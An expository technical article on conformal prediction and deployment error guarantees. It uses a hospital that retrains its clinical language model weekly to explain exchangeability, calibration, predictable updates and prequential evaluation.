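# Exchangeability and predictable updates: what a deployment guarantee must assume when the model keeps changing

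## What a deployment guarantee promises, and what can change after it is made

A deployment guarantee is a mathematical bound on how often a machine-learning system will err once people are using it. Unlike an ordinary test result, which describes cases somebody has already checked, a guarantee covers cases that have not arrived yet. It therefore always depends on some assumption that connects future cases with past ones.

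Many of the best-known guarantees come from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that adds a set of plausible answers to each prediction from any predictive model. The set is larger when the prediction is less certain. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that the set's coverage, the probability that it contains the true answer, is at least a level the user chooses beforehand, such as 90%, however bad the model is. The proof does assume that the data are exchangeable, which means that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. That assumption may fail after deployment, because the cases a system receives in March may differ from those it received in January, and the system itself may change if its developers keep training it.

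### A hospital with a 5% cap

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a regional hospital that runs its own language model to answer clinical questions. The hospital trained the model on its own case library and updates it weekly on local data using LoRA (low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged). A rule-based program checks each answer for problems with dosage, contraindications and guideline citations. The system may withhold an answer, and the hospital's contract requires that at most 5% of the answers it releases fail this check.

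The specialist models that Khosravi and Huo tested failed such checks on 5% to 34% of benchmark questions, so a hospital that released everything would usually exceed the cap and break its contract. The hospital also has to rely on its own records, because data rules forbid it to pool them with those of other hospitals. Khosravi and Huo propose a method for this setting, but the example is useful well beyond it, and the standard vocabulary is easiest to define with this example.

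To decide what to release, the hospital needs a *score*, a number that measures how unsure the model is of its output. One simple score comes from asking the model the same question five times and counting the answers that disagree with the majority. The hospital releases an answer when the score is below some threshold. It picks the threshold using *calibration data*, questions that the model did not train on and for which the result of the check is known. The *loss* measures how bad an outcome is. Here it is 1 if a released answer fails the check and 0 if it passes, so the average loss is the failure rate.

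The operator also sets an *error budget*, α, which is the highest failure rate allowed, here 5%. The *failure probability*, δ, is the allowed chance that the guarantee itself is wrong, for instance because the calibration questions happened to be unusually easy. People often confuse the two, but α is a rate over answers, while δ is a rate over deployments. With δ at 1%, at most one in a hundred such hospitals would see its failure rate exceed the stated bound. Some guarantees have no δ. The basic conformal guarantee, for example, uses α to bound the failure rate averaged over possible calibration sets.

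A guarantee is *finite-sample* if it holds at the sample size in hand, not only in the limit as the data grow. Conformal prediction, for example, sorts the scores of m calibration cases and, with α at 5%, takes as its threshold the score in position 0.95 × (m + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases that is the 95th smallest score, and with 19 cases it is the 19th, which is the largest. With 18 cases the position is still 19, which is past the end of the list, so the method has to return the set of all possible answers. The guarantee still holds, because that set must contain the right answer, but it is no longer useful.

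The hospital could also meet the guarantee trivially by releasing no answers, so a failure rate means little without the share of questions answered. The guarantee also covers only what the loss measures. An answer that passes the check but misleads a doctor counts as a success, and Khosravi and Huo say that harms outside the scope of the check need other safeguards.

### Three readings of "at most 5%"

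The contract's wording leaves open when, and over what, the 5% should hold. There are three common answers.

- A *per-time guarantee* is a probability statement about one round fixed in advance: the thousandth released answer will fail with probability at most 5%. The probability averages over all the ways the data might have turned out.
- An *anytime-valid guarantee* holds at all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The hospital can look at its failure rate every evening, and stop whenever it likes, without spoiling the statement. The bound has to be 5% plus an allowance for chance, since a single failure on the first day could put the rate at 100%. The allowance shrinks as released answers accumulate.
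- A *long-run guarantee* concerns only the average over many rounds. It puts the failure rate at 5% or less eventually, and leaves open how bad any particular stretch may be.

These can disagree on the same stream of answers. Suppose the hospital releases 200 answers a week. In the first week, 60 of them fail. From the second week on, the failure rate stays at 4%.

| End of week | Answers released so far | Failures so far | Failure rate so far |
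|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 60 | 30.0% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 92 | 9.2% |
| 13 | 2,600 | 156 | 6.0% |
| 26 | 5,200 | 260 | 5.0% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 452 | 4.5% |

The long-run promise holds on this stream. The failure rate keeps falling towards 4%, and anyone who looks only at the annual figure will find the contract satisfied. The anytime-valid promise failed in week one, when the first 200 answers contained sixty failures. If every answer had carried a failure risk of 5% or less, the expected number would have been at most ten, and the chance of sixty would have been far below one in a billion. The rate then took half a year to come back under the cap. Khosravi and Huo count an early cluster like this as a breach of contract, even if later performance is good.

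A per-time promise can also hold while some hospitals far exceed their error budget. Suppose a hundred hospitals use the same system, and ten of them have a hidden fault in their records. Half of all released answers fail at those ten, and none fail at the rest. For a hospital that does not know which group it belongs to, the chance that any given answer fails is 10% × 50%, or 5%. If the budget is 5%, the per-time promise holds at every round, even though ten hospitals have ten times that failure rate. An anytime-valid promise with δ at 1% would rule this out. Khosravi and Huo reject per-time guarantees for their hospital because its contract concerns one hospital, so there is no population of hospitals to average over. That seems right for the hospital, though an insurer covering all hundred might reasonably accept the average.

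People settle for guarantees weaker than the anytime-valid one mostly because they require weaker assumptions. Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026), in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, note that methods which adjust their threshold after each error can enforce a long-run average error rate on essentially any stream of data, even one chosen by an adversary. Per-time guarantees need stronger assumptions, such as exchangeable data or some form of stability.

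### What can change

Three things can change after the hospital sets its threshold, and much of the confusion about "distribution shift" comes from treating them as one.

Hospitals see different patients in winter, and a new dosing guideline can make last month's correct answer wrong. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, a study of intensive-care records, lists seasonal variation and revised clinical protocols among the ordinary causes of shift in hospital data. Such change from outside the system is the plainest form of *drift*, and it can occur without anyone touching the model. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four got worse, although nobody altered their parameters, input definitions or decision thresholds. One measure was the calibration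 slope, which is 1 when predicted risks match observed ones and below 1 when predictions are too extreme. For the system that predicts which ward patients will deteriorate, the slope was 1.01 at validation, 0.88 in the first six months of use and 0.71 after that. Its ability to rank patients by risk hardly changed at first, so staff who monitored only the ranking would have noticed the decline late. The decline was much more closely associated with missing and delayed inputs than with changes in the patient population.

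A frozen model's error rate can still change. The study cannot show what caused the change. The four systems were live, and clinicians could act on their outputs, so using the systems may have caused part of the decline.

**The model.** Some models change more often than the hospital's, which is updated weekly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Each version passes a set of tests before release, and the weights stay fixed between releases. With *test-time adaptation*, there may be no such fixed period, because the model adjusts itself during use based on the cases it is answering.

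The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) distinguishes changes to a model's weights from changes to its memory or to the documents it can look up. The distinction matters for repair, because an operator can delete a bad document but has no comparably reliable way to remove an unwanted behavior from the weights. It matters less for a statistical guarantee, because if the same question now gets a different answer, the failure rate may have changed, whatever the cause. Cheng and colleagues accordingly count a rewritten prompt as an update, along with fine-tuning and replacing the model. They also point out that the incoming questions can remain exchangeable even if the model answering them changes every week.

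**The cases can also change because of the model.** In *feedback shift*, the system's own outputs or updates alter the data that reach it later. Researchers who study this speak of "performative" prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In the first, a model estimates a transplant patient's chance of survival at 9%, and the hospital reserves a scarce form of life support for patients above 10%. The patient does not receive it and dies. When the developers retrain the model on such outcomes, its estimate for similar patients drops to zero. In the second, a model predicts septic shock, the doctors treat the patient at once, and the shock does not occur. The prediction then counts as a false alarm, so the model looks less accurate the better the doctors respond.

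Feedback can also change who turns up. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions a triage system that changes the pattern of patients' arrivals but not the relation between symptoms and illness. Feedback shift is not necessarily a malfunction, since a hospital that buys a model to improve care is hoping for some. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions, because it has not changed the data.

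Users cause it too, by adjusting to the tool. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,893 people to an older image generator (DALL-E 2) or a newer one (DALL-E 3), without telling them which, and asked them to recreate a target image. The newer model gave closer copies. Running the prompts written for the older model through the newer one recovered only 51% of the gain. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts, which they found by trial and error within a session of at most 25 minutes. Recreating pictures for a bonus is very different from clinical work, but calibration can face the same problem, because the questions the hospital collected under last month's version may differ from those doctors ask this month's.

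| Process | Cases change on their own | Model changes | Cases change because of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal change | Yes | No | No |
| Retraining | No | Yes, at each new version | Often, as people react to the new version |
| Test-time adaptation | No | Yes, possibly at every case | Possibly, for the same reason |
| User adaptation | No | No | Yes |

Real deployments mix the rows. The hospital's winter patients enter its training data, so a seasonal change in the cases becomes a change in the model about a week later. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, argue that shift is rarely all of one kind, and they model the data at round t as a blend,

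$$(1-w_t)\,D(\theta) + w_t\,P_t,$$

where $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases that the deployed model $\theta$ brings about, $P_t$ is what the outside world supplies at that moment, and the weight $w_t$, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions. At $w_t = 0$ all the shift is feedback, and at $w_t = 1$ none of it is.

The hospital needs to know which of these changes leave its 5% guarantee intact, and what it must assume for each. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives one answer for feedback. It assumes a limit, L, on how far the data can move for a given change in the model, and requires valid coverage at the point where retraining has settled down. If L is below 1, this is possible but takes more data than it would without feedback, about four times as much when L is 0.5 and about a hundred times as much when L is 0.9. If L is 1 or more,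 no method can guarantee, in every such environment, both valid coverage and a prediction set that rules anything out. To use this result, the hospital would need to know L, but L applies to every model it might deploy, and the hospital can observe how the data respond only to models it has deployed.

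## Exchangeability and the proofs that rest on it

To tell which of these changes break the hospital's guarantee, one has to know what its proof assumes. For conformal prediction that is mainly exchangeability, the condition that every order of arrival is equally likely. Formally, the random variables $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ are *exchangeable* if, for every permutation $\sigma$ of the numbers 1 to n,

$$(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)\stackrel{d}{=}(Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n)}),$$

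where the sign $\stackrel{d}{=}$ means that both lists have the same joint distribution. For the hospital, each $Z_i$ is a question together with its correct answer.

Independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data, which are independent draws from a single distribution, are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data can be dependent. Suppose somebody has two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, picks one at random and tosses it twice. Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, compare this case (the second row below) with two others.

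| Two tosses | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin known to land heads 90% of the time | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| One of the two bent coins, picked at random | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Tosses that tend to disagree | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

All three rows are exchangeable, because heads-then-tails is as likely as tails-then-heads. Only the first row is independent. In the second, the chance of heads rises from 50% before any toss to 82% (0.41/0.50) after one head, because the first toss gives information about which coin it is.

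De Finetti's theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence has the structure in the second row, in which a distribution is first chosen at random and the cases are then drawn independently from it. A finite sequence can be exchangeable without having that structure, as the third row shows.

Kuchibhotla (2020) points out in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* that identically distributed data need not be exchangeable. If we toss a fair coin and record the result twice, then toss it again and record the new result once, each of the three entries is equally likely to be heads or tails. But the first two always agree and the last two differ half the time, so the order matters. Hospital records can also fail to be exchangeable if one patient's questions arrive in a cluster.

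### From a rank to a coverage guarantee

In *split conformal prediction*, the operator trains a model on one set of data and uses the model to fix a score function s(x, y), which measures how badly a candidate answer y fits a question x. The operator then scores n calibration cases not used in training. The guarantee follows in five steps.

1. One fixed function produces the n calibration scores and the score of the new question's correct answer. Since the cases are exchangeable, these n + 1 scores are exchangeable too.
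2. The rank of the new score among all n + 1 is therefore equally likely to be 1, 2, and so on up to n + 1. (Kuchibhotla's proof breaks ties at random.)
3. The chance that this rank is at most k is k/(n + 1). If k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, the chance is at least 1 − α.
4. The operator cannot rank a score that nobody has seen yet. But the new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 exactly when it is no larger than the kth smallest of the n old ones, and the operator does know that number. It becomes the threshold.
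5. The prediction set consists of every candidate answer that scores at or below the threshold. It contains the correct answer exactly when that answer's score is at or below the threshold, which has probability at least 1 − α.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k = 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest calibration score and the coverage is 90/100. Ties can only raise the coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), so the sets are no larger than the model's errors require. The 1 in n + 1 counts the new case, and leaving it out can lower coverage. With 100 calibration cases, the 90th smallest score would cover only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the operator needs the 91st.

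### The line that fails

A second version of the proof, from Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, isolates the point at which exchangeability enters. Call a case "strange" if its score is above the (1 − α) quantile of all n + 1 scores. In the example, that means one of the ten largest out of a hundred. The prediction set misses the correct answer exactly when the new case is strange, and

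$$P(\text{new case strange})=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}P(\text{case } i \text{ strange})=\frac{E[\text{number of strange cases}]}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

Only the first equality needs exchangeability. It holds because the new case is as likely as any of the others to have a score above the 90% quantile. The remaining steps follow from counting, since at most ten scores out of a hundred can be above that quantile, however the scores were generated.

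This equality fails if the new case comes from a different distribution. Suppose the 99 calibration questions date from the summer, and the new question comes from the winter, when questions are harder, so it has a 30% chance of being strange. If there are no ties, exactly ten of the hundred questions are strange. The expected number of strange summer questions is therefore 9.7, which gives each a chance of about 9.8%. The average chance over all hundred is still 10%, but the new question's chance is 30%.

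Barber and colleagues observed a milder failure in real data. They predicted how much electricity two Australian states would transfer between them at 3,444 points in time over two and a half years, using all the earlier observations each time. With the data in their original order, standard conformal prediction achieved 85.2% coverage against a target of 90%, and the shortfall was concentrated in a long middle stretch when transfers were noisier. When they shuffled the same data, coverage was 89.9%. Shuffling changes only the order, so the order must account for most of the gap. In another experiment, they calibrated on US counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in the Democratic vote in all other counties. Coverage fell to 74.3%. If outcomes instead become less noisy over time, the sets cover more than they need to.

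An operator can check past records for such trouble with a *permutation test*. The test might compare the average score in the first half of the records with that in the second half, then repeat the comparison on 999 random shuffles. If only four shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999), or 0.005, which is strong evidence that the records are not exchangeable. A high p-value is weaker evidence that they are exchangeable, because the test detects only changes that affect the chosen comparison, and only in cases that have already arrived.

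The equality also fails if an earlier version of the model produced the old scores, even if the questions have not changed. Suppose last week's model scored the 99 calibration cases and this week's model scores the new one. Two different functions then produced the hundred scores, so step 1 no longer holds. This matters even if the new model is no worse. An update that doubled every score would leave the ranking of answers unchanged, but many correct answers would now score above the old threshold and drop out of the prediction set.

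The obvious repair is to rescore the old cases with the new model, which works if the update did not use those cases. If it did, the new model tends to fit them better than it fits the new case. Kuchibhotla gives a small example of the problem. If we average the first nine of ten exchangeable numbers and subtract that average from all ten, the results are generally no longer exchangeable, because only the first nine helped set the average. If the numbers are independent with variance σ², each of the first nine differences has variance (8/9)σ², while the tenth has variance (10/9)σ² and so tends to look unusual only because its number was left out of the average.

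A model fine-tuned on its own calibration cases is likely to have the same problem on a larger scale. It fits those cases too well, so their scores and the resulting threshold are too low. Even light use of the calibration data can void the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of an analyst who picks whichever of two finished models has the smaller error on the calibration set. A hospital that updates its model every week would therefore have to keep some cases out of every update and rescore them each time. In their work on rolling conformal prediction, Cheng and colleagues study what coverage remains when the score function changes over time.

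### Fitting that ignores the order

Holding cases back for calibration leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when data are scarce. *Full conformal prediction* avoids this by using every case for both. For each candidate answer y, the operator pairs y with the new question, adds the pair to the n old cases, trains the model on all n + 1, and uses that model to score them all. The candidate stays in the prediction set unless its score is unusual compared with the others.

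Most of these candidates are wrong, so most of the models are trained on a false case. This does not affect coverage, which depends only on the run where y is the correct answer. In that run, the new case plays the same role in training as the other n, so the earlier proof still applies. The method requires one round of training for every candidate answer, which rules it out for a large language model that writes free text.

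Barber and colleagues state that full conformal prediction needs both exchangeable data and a fitting algorithm that treats its data symmetrically, so that the same cases in a different order give the same model. Ordinary least squares meets the symmetry assumption. An algorithm violates it if it gives recent cases more weight, discards everything before the last sudden change, or uses the previous outcome to predict the next one. The scores can then fail to be exchangeable even when the data are.

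Fine-tuning a neural network usually depends on the order of the data, since each step starts from the weights produced by the previous step. Random shuffling solves this for a single training run, because Barber and colleagues require only that a randomised algorithm produce the same distribution of fitted models for every order. Shuffling does not help with a chain of weekly updates, in which the latest week's cases always come last. The hospital could pool all the weeks, shuffle them and retrain from the start, but the model would then lose any information about recent change that the order contained. Barber and colleagues modify full conformal prediction to allow algorithms that depend on order, and they bound the coverage lost when the data drift.

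Split conformal prediction automatically meets the symmetry condition because its model does not depend on the calibration cases. Its users can therefore not notice the condition until someone updates the model on those cases.

### Losses other than a missed answer

Coverage treats every miss alike, but an operator may care about a loss that varies in degree, such as the share of a patient's relevant drug interactions that an answer omits. *Conformal risk control* extends the argument to any loss that is bounded, here between 0 and 1, and that never increases as the operator raises a setting λ to make the model more cautious. In this example, raising λ makes the model list more interactions.

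Write $L_i(\lambda)$ for the loss on case i. The operator chooses $\hat\lambda$, the smallest setting for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

The extra 1 stands for the worst possible loss on the new case. An imaginary operator who could also see the new case would choose $\lambda^*$, the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Because the actual loss on the new case cannot exceed 1, $\lambda^*$ is never larger than $\hat\lambda$. The real operator is therefore at least as cautious as the imaginary one, so its loss on the new case is no higher. Because $\lambda^*$ depends on all n + 1 cases symmetrically, exchangeability makes the expected loss on the new case at $\lambda^*$ equal to the expected average loss over all of them, which is at most α. Under a mild continuity condition, the real operator's expected loss on the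 new case is therefore also at most α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the split conformal guarantee in this way. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the losses on the calibration cases may total at most 9. If the loss is 1 for a missed answer and 0 otherwise, up to nine of the 99 cases can be misses, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest score.

The condition that the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter affects which failure rate the hospital can control. Counting a loss whenever the hospital releases an answer that fails the check meets the condition, because a stricter threshold can only reduce such releases. The failure rate *among released answers* may not meet it, because a stricter threshold might withhold a larger share of the good answers than of the bad ones and so raise the rate. If the hospital limits released failures to 5% of all questions asked but releases answers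 to only half of them, up to 10% of the released answers could fail, which would break the contract.

### The calibration set the operator holds

The 90% in the example is an average over possible calibration sets, so it is not guaranteed for the one set that a hospital holds. If those 99 cases happened to be easy, the threshold will be too low for every later question until the hospital recalibrates.

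For i.i.d. data without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive how much coverage varies from one calibration set to another. If (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, coverage conditional on the calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). For n = 99 and α = 0.1, its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give less than 85%. With n = 999, the standard deviation is just under 1 point. Average coverage is 90% at both sizes, so the main benefit of a larger set is that any one operator's coverage is less likely to be far from 90%.

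An operator who wants assurance about its own calibration set can choose a stricter threshold and accept a probability δ that coverage still falls below the target. With 99 calibration cases, using the 96th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 90th leaves under 1% of calibration sets with coverage below 90%. The stricter threshold also makes the prediction sets larger.

This stronger statement needs more than exchangeability. Suppose a fixed list of a hundred different cases is put in random order and the first 99 are used for calibration. The cases are exchangeable, and the average coverage is 90%. But anyone who knows the list and has seen the first 99 cases knows the last one. Coverage given those 99 is therefore either 100% or zero, and it is zero in one ordering out of ten. Full conformal prediction can fail this way even on i.i.d. data. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct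 a score function that gives zero coverage for roughly a fraction α of training sets. They describe it as highly degenerate, and ordinary scores may well do better.

Shafer and Vovk explain the difference in terms of bets. Before any data arrive, it is safe to offer odds of 19 to 1 that a 95% prediction set will contain the correct answer. After seeing the data, one may want to withdraw the offer. If there are only two possible answers, the set sometimes contains both and is certain to be right, and sometimes contains neither and is certain to be wrong. The 95% applies to the procedure, and an individual set can be much more or less reliable.

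They also show that an operator that keeps learning the outcomes can get a guarantee about its own record. In their setting, each correct answer arrives before the next prediction and is added to the data used to set the next threshold. If the whole stream is exchangeable and the scores treat past cases symmetrically, the share of misses over a long run is very unlikely to be much above α. A hospital could use this result only if it learned the correct answer to every question, including those it declined to answer.

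Averaging also hides differences between kinds of case, so coverage can be 90% overall but only 70% for questions about children. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrate a separate threshold for each group when there are only a few known groups. The guarantee then holds within each group, but each threshold is calibrated on fewer cases.

### Why exchangeability became the default

The rank argument does not depend on how the model works or how good it is. If a poor model gives high scores to correct answers, the threshold rises to match and the prediction sets become large, but they still contain the correct answer at the promised rate. The argument also holds for small samples, and the operator does not need to know the distribution of the data, because the rank of the new score is uniform whatever that distribution is.

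Older methods require more assumptions. The textbook prediction interval for linear regression assumes that the relation is linear and the errors are normal, and much of nonparametric statistics assumes that the distribution is smooth. Such conditions are hard to verify for a large neural network. Exchangeability places no conditions on the network itself, so a developer can add split conformal prediction to any finished model without knowing what is inside it.

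## Predictable updates: a model that has seen only the past

Split conformal prediction suits a finished model, but the hospital's model changes every week. Many guarantees for changing models therefore place their main condition on the updates instead of the cases. The hospital may change the model as often and as drastically as it likes, provided that each version uses only earlier rounds and is in place before the next case arrives. Statisticians call such an update *predictable*, meaning that the past determines it by the time the model scores the new case, even if nobody could have foreseen it months ahead.

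### History and measurability

The *history* at the end of round t is everything observed up to then, including the hospital's own choices. Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, defines it, in slightly different notation, as

$$\mathcal{F}_t=\sigma(h_1,h_2,\dots,h_t),$$

where $h_i$ is the record of round i. For the hospital, that record consists of the question $x_i$, its correct answer $y_i$ and the action taken. The symbol σ stands for the collection of all events that these observations settle, such as "at least three of the first ten answers failed". The collection grows from round to round, and mathematicians call the growing sequence a *filtration*.

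A quantity is *measurable* with respect to $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ if the record of the first t − 1 rounds determines its value. The model $f_t$ used in round t is predictable if it is measurable in this sense. Any rule for choosing the model from the record is allowed, including retraining from scratch or buying a different model. Training often involves chance, such as random shuffling, so Zaichyk also allows drawing the model at random from a distribution that depends only on the record.

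The model may use anything in the current question, because predictability concerns the function that turns questions into answers. A system that adapts to a question's wording before answering can therefore be predictable, if its method of adapting was in place beforehand and does not use the outcome.

The benefit lies in what each observed loss then measures. Given the history, $f_t$ is one fixed function, so

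$$E[\ell(f_t(x_t),y_t)\mid\mathcal{F}_{t-1}]=R_t,$$

where ℓ is the loss and $R_t$ is the *conditional risk*, the expected loss of the version in use on the coming case. The observed loss minus $R_t$ therefore averages to zero given the history, and martingale inequalities can turn this into a guarantee without exchangeable data.

Choosing a model version after checking its answer can make the logged failure rate too low. Suppose the hospital keeps two versions of its model, and each fails on half of all questions, independently of the other. If the hospital picks a version before each question, by any rule based on the past, the expected failure rate is 50%. If it waits for the check and then logs whichever version passed, it logs a failure only when both fail, so the expected rate drops to 25%.

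The hospital can secure predictability by keeping to a fixed order in every round.

1. Fix the model, the score function and the threshold.
2. Receive the next case.
3. Score it, and decide whether to release the answer.
4. See the outcome.
5. Update the model, using this round and earlier ones.

Khosravi and Huo assume that information from round t may enter their hospital's model only in the version used in round t + 1. Cheng and colleagues put the same condition on a continually updated language-model pipeline but otherwise let the operator change the pipeline freely.

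In Zaichyk's model, the distribution of the next case may depend on outside events and on everything the system has done so far. Drift and feedback shift can therefore change the conditional risk, and the updates will still be predictable.

### Test, then train

Statisticians call this approach *prequential* evaluation, from "predictive" and "sequential". Dawid (1984) set it out in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, and Dawid and Vovk (1999) developed its theory in *Prequential probability*. A forecaster issues each forecast just before the outcome is known. Dawid and Vovk require that any verdict on the forecaster depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed, not on what the forecaster would have said had events gone differently. In the hospital's case, an inspector can therefore judge the model's record from a log of scores and outcomes, without understanding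 how the model works. The inspector does need proof that each score came before its outcome.

Researchers who work with data streams call the procedure "test, then train". *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug et al., 2022) describes it as the most common evaluation strategy in practice, and notes that it gives a more pessimistic estimate than periodic tests on held-out data because it includes the poor early versions of the model. The hospital's estimate should include those versions if it released their answers.

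Cross-validation also keeps each case out of the model that predicts it, but it does not restrict that model to past cases. If cases 3 and 7 are in different folds, each helps train the model that predicts the other, so no ordering of the cases could make both models depend only on the past. *Prequential Analysis*, a tutorial from the NIPS machine-learning conference, identifies this as a source of bias avoided by prequential evaluation, which forecasts each case using only earlier ones.

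Dawid and Vovk justify the approach with a law of large numbers. If each forecast is the true probability of the outcome given the past, the average difference between outcomes and forecasts tends to zero with probability 1, whatever the joint distribution of the outcomes. This also holds over only the rounds a critic selects, as long as the critic keeps selecting rounds and chooses each one before seeing its outcome.

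### A condition on the operator

Exchangeability is a claim about the world. The hospital can test it on past records, but has to assume it for next month's cases.

Predictability depends on what the hospital did, so software can enforce it by serving only versions whose files are locked and by letting the training job read only cases with logged outcomes. An inspector can later check any round by confirming that the archived version's training list contains only earlier cases, then running that version on the question to see whether it reproduces the logged score. This audit covers only what was logged. If a developer reads today's failures, edits the prompt and reruns today's questions, the audit will miss the edit unless the system also logs prompts.

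Neither exchangeability nor predictable updating implies the other. Suppose the hospital receives day and night questions in strict alternation, and 2% of day answers and 8% of night answers fail. Suppose also that all outcomes are independent and that updates to the model leave both rates unchanged. The chance that a day answer fails and the next night answer passes is 0.02 × 0.92, or about 1.8%. The chance of a pass followed by a failure is 0.98 × 0.08, or about 7.8%. These probabilities differ, so the outcomes are not exchangeable. The hospital can still update the model predictably between rounds. Without assuming exchangeability, it should expect 50 failures over 1,000 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 7.

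The risk can still be high or uneven when updates are predictable. Here every second round is a night round with a conditional risk of 8%, though the average risk meets a 5% cap. A forecaster who announced 5% every time would look accurate over all rounds, but anyone who checked only the night rounds would find the forecasts 3 points too low.

For the opposite case, suppose the hospital shuffles 1,000 old questions, fine-tunes its model on all of them, and then tests it on them in the shuffled order. Shuffling makes the questions exchangeable, but the model has already trained on every answer before it sees the first test question. If the model has memorised the answers, the log will contain no failures, even if it fails on 30% of new questions.

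The model is formally predictable if the history includes all 1,000 questions and their answers, since the hospital had them before scoring began. But the conditional risk in each round is then the risk on one known question, which is zero here and does not measure the risk on future patients. A useful history must include everything the model has seen, and the next case must still be new given that history.

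### Exchangeable cases without a constant risk

In an exchangeable sequence, every round has the same chance of failure before any outcomes are known. But the conditional risk can change as outcomes are observed, as it does in Pólya's urn. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. At each step somebody draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, notes that Pólya used it to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things.

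The draws are exchangeable. The chance of red, red, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and the other two orders of two reds and one black have the same chance. In general, the probability of a sequence depends only on how many reds it contains. Yet the chance that the next ball is red is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one red and 3/4 after two. After n draws with k reds it is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

All values of k from 0 to n are equally likely, so the share of red converges to a limit that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If red stands for a failed answer, every answer has a 50% chance of failing as judged at the start, but one hospital in ten will end up with a failure rate above 90%. By de Finetti's theorem, this is the same as the bent-coin example, except that the failure rate can take any value from 0 to 1 instead of only two. The conditional risk changes because the outcomes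 gradually reveal which rate applies.

*Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables* (Berti, Pratelli and Rigo, 2004) studies a condition weaker than exchangeability that keeps this feature. A sequence is *conditionally identically distributed* (c.i.d.) if, at every point, all future observations have the same distribution given the past. That shared distribution may change as the past grows, as it does in the urn. Every exchangeable sequence is c.i.d., and a c.i.d. sequence is exchangeable exactly when it is stationary, meaning that shifting it in time does not change its joint distribution.

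Berti and colleagues construct c.i.d. sequences that are not exchangeable by varying the number of balls added to an urn after each draw. The table compares the ordinary urn with one that gains one ball after the first draw and two after the second.

| Balls added | Red, red, black | Red, black, red | Black, red, red |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after each draw | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| One, then two | 1/15 | 1/15 | 1/10 |

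In the second row the order matters, because the second draw influences the third more than the first draw does. The number of balls added after a draw must be predictable, meaning that it may depend on earlier draws but not on that draw itself. Suppose the rule adds two balls after a red draw and one after a black. The chance of red on the second draw is 3/4 after a red and 1/3 after a black, which averages to about 54%. The first draw had a 50% chance of red, so the sequence is no longer c.i.d.

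The c.i.d. condition still excludes some data streams, such as the alternating day and night outcomes, where the next outcome and the one after it have different failure rates. *Limit theorems for almost conditionally identically distributed random variables* (Battiston and Cappello, 2026) relaxes the condition further. Given the past, the distributions of the next observation and the one after it may differ by a limited amount at each step. The difference is measured in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the limits add up to a finite total, the sequence becomes exchangeable in the long run, and the average of any bounded quantity converges. Measurements from an instrument whose noise gradually stabilises can meet this condition. The day and night outcomes do not, because their distributions differ by 0.06 at every step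 and the total grows without bound. A hospital whose outcomes alternate this way can still update its model predictably.

### Hard cases

In practice, most doubts about predictability concern what counts as a round and what the model has seen.

Suppose 100 questions arrive together and the hospital updates the model once it has the results for 50. Predictability holds if the update used only those 50, the new version handles only the other 50, and the hospital settled the order before seeing any results. It fails if the update used all 100 and the hospital then scored some of them again. Treating each batch as one round is simpler. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) describes this approach, which is to train on the first block of data, test on the second, then train on both and test on the third. One variant leaves a gap between the training and test blocks to reduce the dependence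 between them. To show compliance, the hospital needs a record of which version gave each answer and which cases went into each update. Dates alone are not enough, because both versions may have run on the same day.

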